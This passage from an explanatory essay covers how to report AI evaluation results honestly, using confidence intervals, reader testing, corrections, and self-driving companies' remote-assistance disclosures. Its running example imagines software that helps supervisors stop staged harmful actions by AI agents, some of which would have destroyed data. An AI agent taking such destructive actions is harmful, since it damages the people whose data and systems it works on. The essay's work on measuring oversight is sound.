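If the company kept its benchmark score, it would also have to decide what the interval should cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. If the software always gives the same answers, its accuracy on these 250 logs is exactly 88 percent. For similar logs, the 95 percent interval runs from 83 to 91 percent. A buyer needs this interval because the buyer's logs aren't in the benchmark. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger set.

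Finally, the company should ask what it would have written if the median delay had been 1.5 seconds. It would probably have replaced the heartbeat with something that takes two seconds, which suggests that it chose the heartbeat because a heartbeat takes longer than the actual delay. The comparison with the software off passes this test, because buyers would need it even more if the software had made no difference. Critics who quote the 14-second delay should likewise ask whether they would have quoted the slowest warning if it had taken 0.7 seconds.

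The company could write down its comparator and what would count as a bad result before it runs the test, when it is easier to be honest about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a related criterion, under which developers state what evidence would have overturned their conclusions and whether they recorded this in advance.

After these steps, the company could write:

> We staged 400 harmful actions by AI agents in our offices. With our software, supervisors stopped 130 of 200 before the agent did any damage (95 percent confidence interval, 58 to 71 percent). Without it, they stopped 24 of 200 (8 to 17 percent). Of the 70 actions that got past supervisors using our software, three would have destroyed data permanently. Half of our warnings appear within half a second, but about 1 in 50 takes more than five seconds, and the slowest in our tests took 14. In ordinary use, we expect about 1 warning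 in 20 to be about a real danger. We haven't tested whether making agents ask for approval first would work better.

### Testing the claim on readers

The company now needs to know whether readers understand the new version better than the draft. Even experts on risk communication have failed to predict how people would judge their sentences, so the company shouldn't rely on its own opinion.

The company should recruit people who buy or manage business software and show each person one version at random. They should be able to keep the text in front of them, as a buyer would. The main question could be "If agents attempted 100 harmful actions, how many would a supervisor using this software stop in time?" The company's tests suggest the answer is about 65. Before seeing any responses, the company should decide what counts as a false belief, such as any answer above 80. It can also ask how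 long the slowest warning took and what share of warnings are real. But it should choose one main question in advance, because asking several makes it more likely to find a difference by chance.

Suppose the company hopes to cut the share of readers with the false belief from 40 to 25 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall that large (the test's power), at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of readers it needs for each version is approximately:

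*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket reflects how much the answers vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the company hopes to find. The company therefore needs about 150 readers per version, or 300 in all. Detecting a smaller improvement would take far more readers, such as nearly 1,500 per version for a fall from 40 to 35 percent.

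A successful result may still leave too many readers misled. If 25 percent of readers have a false belief about whether a supervisor can protect their data, the company is still misleading what the FTC would probably call a significant minority. The company should also count readers who are too pessimistic, such as those who answer below 50, because a revision that frightens people into underestimating the software replaces one false belief with another. It should count "don't know" answers separately, because a confusing text can reduce false beliefs by making readers give up.

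A company that can't afford 300 readers can start with ten. If 40 percent of people misunderstand the draft, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of the ten will. Ten readers are too few to measure how common a misunderstanding is, but the company can ask each of them to explain their answer, and those explanations may be enough to fix the sentence.

### Publishing the source and correcting errors

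The company should publish its counts and definitions. It should also publish its test dates and software version, because an update could change any of the results. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes giving documentation its own version number, separate from the model's, so that readers can tell a corrected account from the original. The draft lists confidence intervals only under an optional heading. It covers models and datasets rather than complete systems, so the monitoring company, which tested its software together with human supervisors, would have to describe more than the draft requires.

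The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics is stronger on corrections. Under the code, government statisticians should explain the size and cause of an error when they correct it. Companies can adopt the code voluntarily, but it is for official statistics and offers little help with tasks such as choosing a human baseline for software.

A correction should reach the people who saw the mistake. If the company finds that supervisors actually stopped 110 actions instead of 130, quietly editing its website won't help a buyer who decided based on last month's brochure. The company should write to its customers and to any journalist or official who repeated the number.

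### Questions for a legislator or journalist

Someone who hears only the finished claim can use these questions to find out how the company arrived at it:

- What exactly did you measure, and what did you count it over?
- How many cases did you test, and what happened in the worst ones?
- Did both sides of the comparison have the same definitions and conditions?
- What result would have worried you?
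- What else could I do instead, and how does that option compare?
- Where can I see the data, and has anyone outside your organization checked them?

Asking what result would be worrying is especially useful because the question is hard to answer with another slogan. A company that can't say what value of its own number would be bad probably hasn't thought about what the number means for safety. Critics who make alarming claims should have to answer the same questions.

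### Fitting a claim into five minutes

The monitoring company's finished claim is under 120 words and takes less than a minute to read aloud, so it is short enough for a hearing, where a witness may have only five minutes for an opening statement. If the company needs a shorter version, it could say: "In our tests, supervisors stopped about two-thirds of harmful actions with our software and about one in eight without it. Three of the actions they missed would have destroyed data permanently."

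Being accurate often takes no extra time. Moravy could have told the Senate that Tesla's record was about twice as good as that of people driving modern Teslas by hand, which is hardly longer than "seven-fold improvement". Witnesses can put the intervals and definitions in their written testimony.

Some details have to go. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that unnecessary information makes it harder for readers to find what they need. The witness should keep the qualification whose omission would most change the committee's decision. For the monitoring software, that means keeping the 70 actions that supervisors failed to stop and leaving out the median delay.

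The objection is partly right, because "faster than a heartbeat" is easier to remember than any of these versions, and an honest witness may lose attention to a rival who uses it. The best remedy is for committee members to question the rival.

### When companies publish nothing

The more serious objection is that strict standards will lead companies to publish no numbers. When Senator Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often humans assist their cars, all seven refused to say. May Mobility replied that the rate keeps changing as the technology improves, that the figures "could be misleading" because companies don't measure it in a standard way, and that the information is confidential.

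May Mobility has a point about standardization, because one company might count every request for help and another only those that a human answers. A cautious car that often requests help may also be safer than one that never does and makes mistakes, so ranking the companies by a single rate could make the most cautious one look the worst.

But this is a reason to define the rate, and Markey's question had already partly done so. He suggested counting sessions per mile or per trip, and asked what share of them changed the car's driving plan. A company could answer in two sentences, here with invented figures: "In March, our cars asked for help 12 times per 1,000 miles, including requests they later withdrew. A person answered three of the 12, and one answer changed what the car did." Stating the month addresses the objection that the rate keeps changing. Companies publish favorable crash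 rates even though those change too.

Percentages can mislead when the total is missing. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now, and presented this as progress. It didn't give the total number of interactions. Suppose there were 1,000 in 2022, 900 about obstacles and 100 about other problems. Motional's percentages would fit a fall in the total to about 106, with the other problems still at 100, which would be a large improvement. They would also fit a total that is still 1,000, with the other problems up from 100 to 940.

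Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold a number, because a competitor might learn from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a compromise for sensitive test details, in which the developer shows them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement. Self-driving companies could give their assistance rates to federal road-safety regulators, who could publish a range for the whole industry. As Interiano explained, Aurora offered Markey's staff a private briefing, but the public learns nothing from one unless somebody reports the result.

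The seven refusals show that companies withhold numbers when no federal standard for remote assistance exists, so they can't show that strict standards cause silence. Still, critics can make the problem worse by how they treat disclosure. May Mobility gave its worst-case latency in later correspondence, and a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey then criticized that latency as possibly too slow. The report also named Aurora and Tesla for giving no latency figures, but it had no numbers of theirs to criticize. A company lawyer comparing these outcomes might well advise against disclosure next time.

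Critics can reduce this incentive by treating a missing number as at least as bad as a mediocre one. Legislators can require every company to report the number, using the same definition, so that candid companies aren't at a disadvantage.

Until then, a company that withholds a number should not make claims that depend on it. Nuro told Markey that its system is designed to handle "the vast majority of driving scenarios independently", but refused to say how often humans help. The claim may be true, but nobody outside Nuro can check it without that rate.
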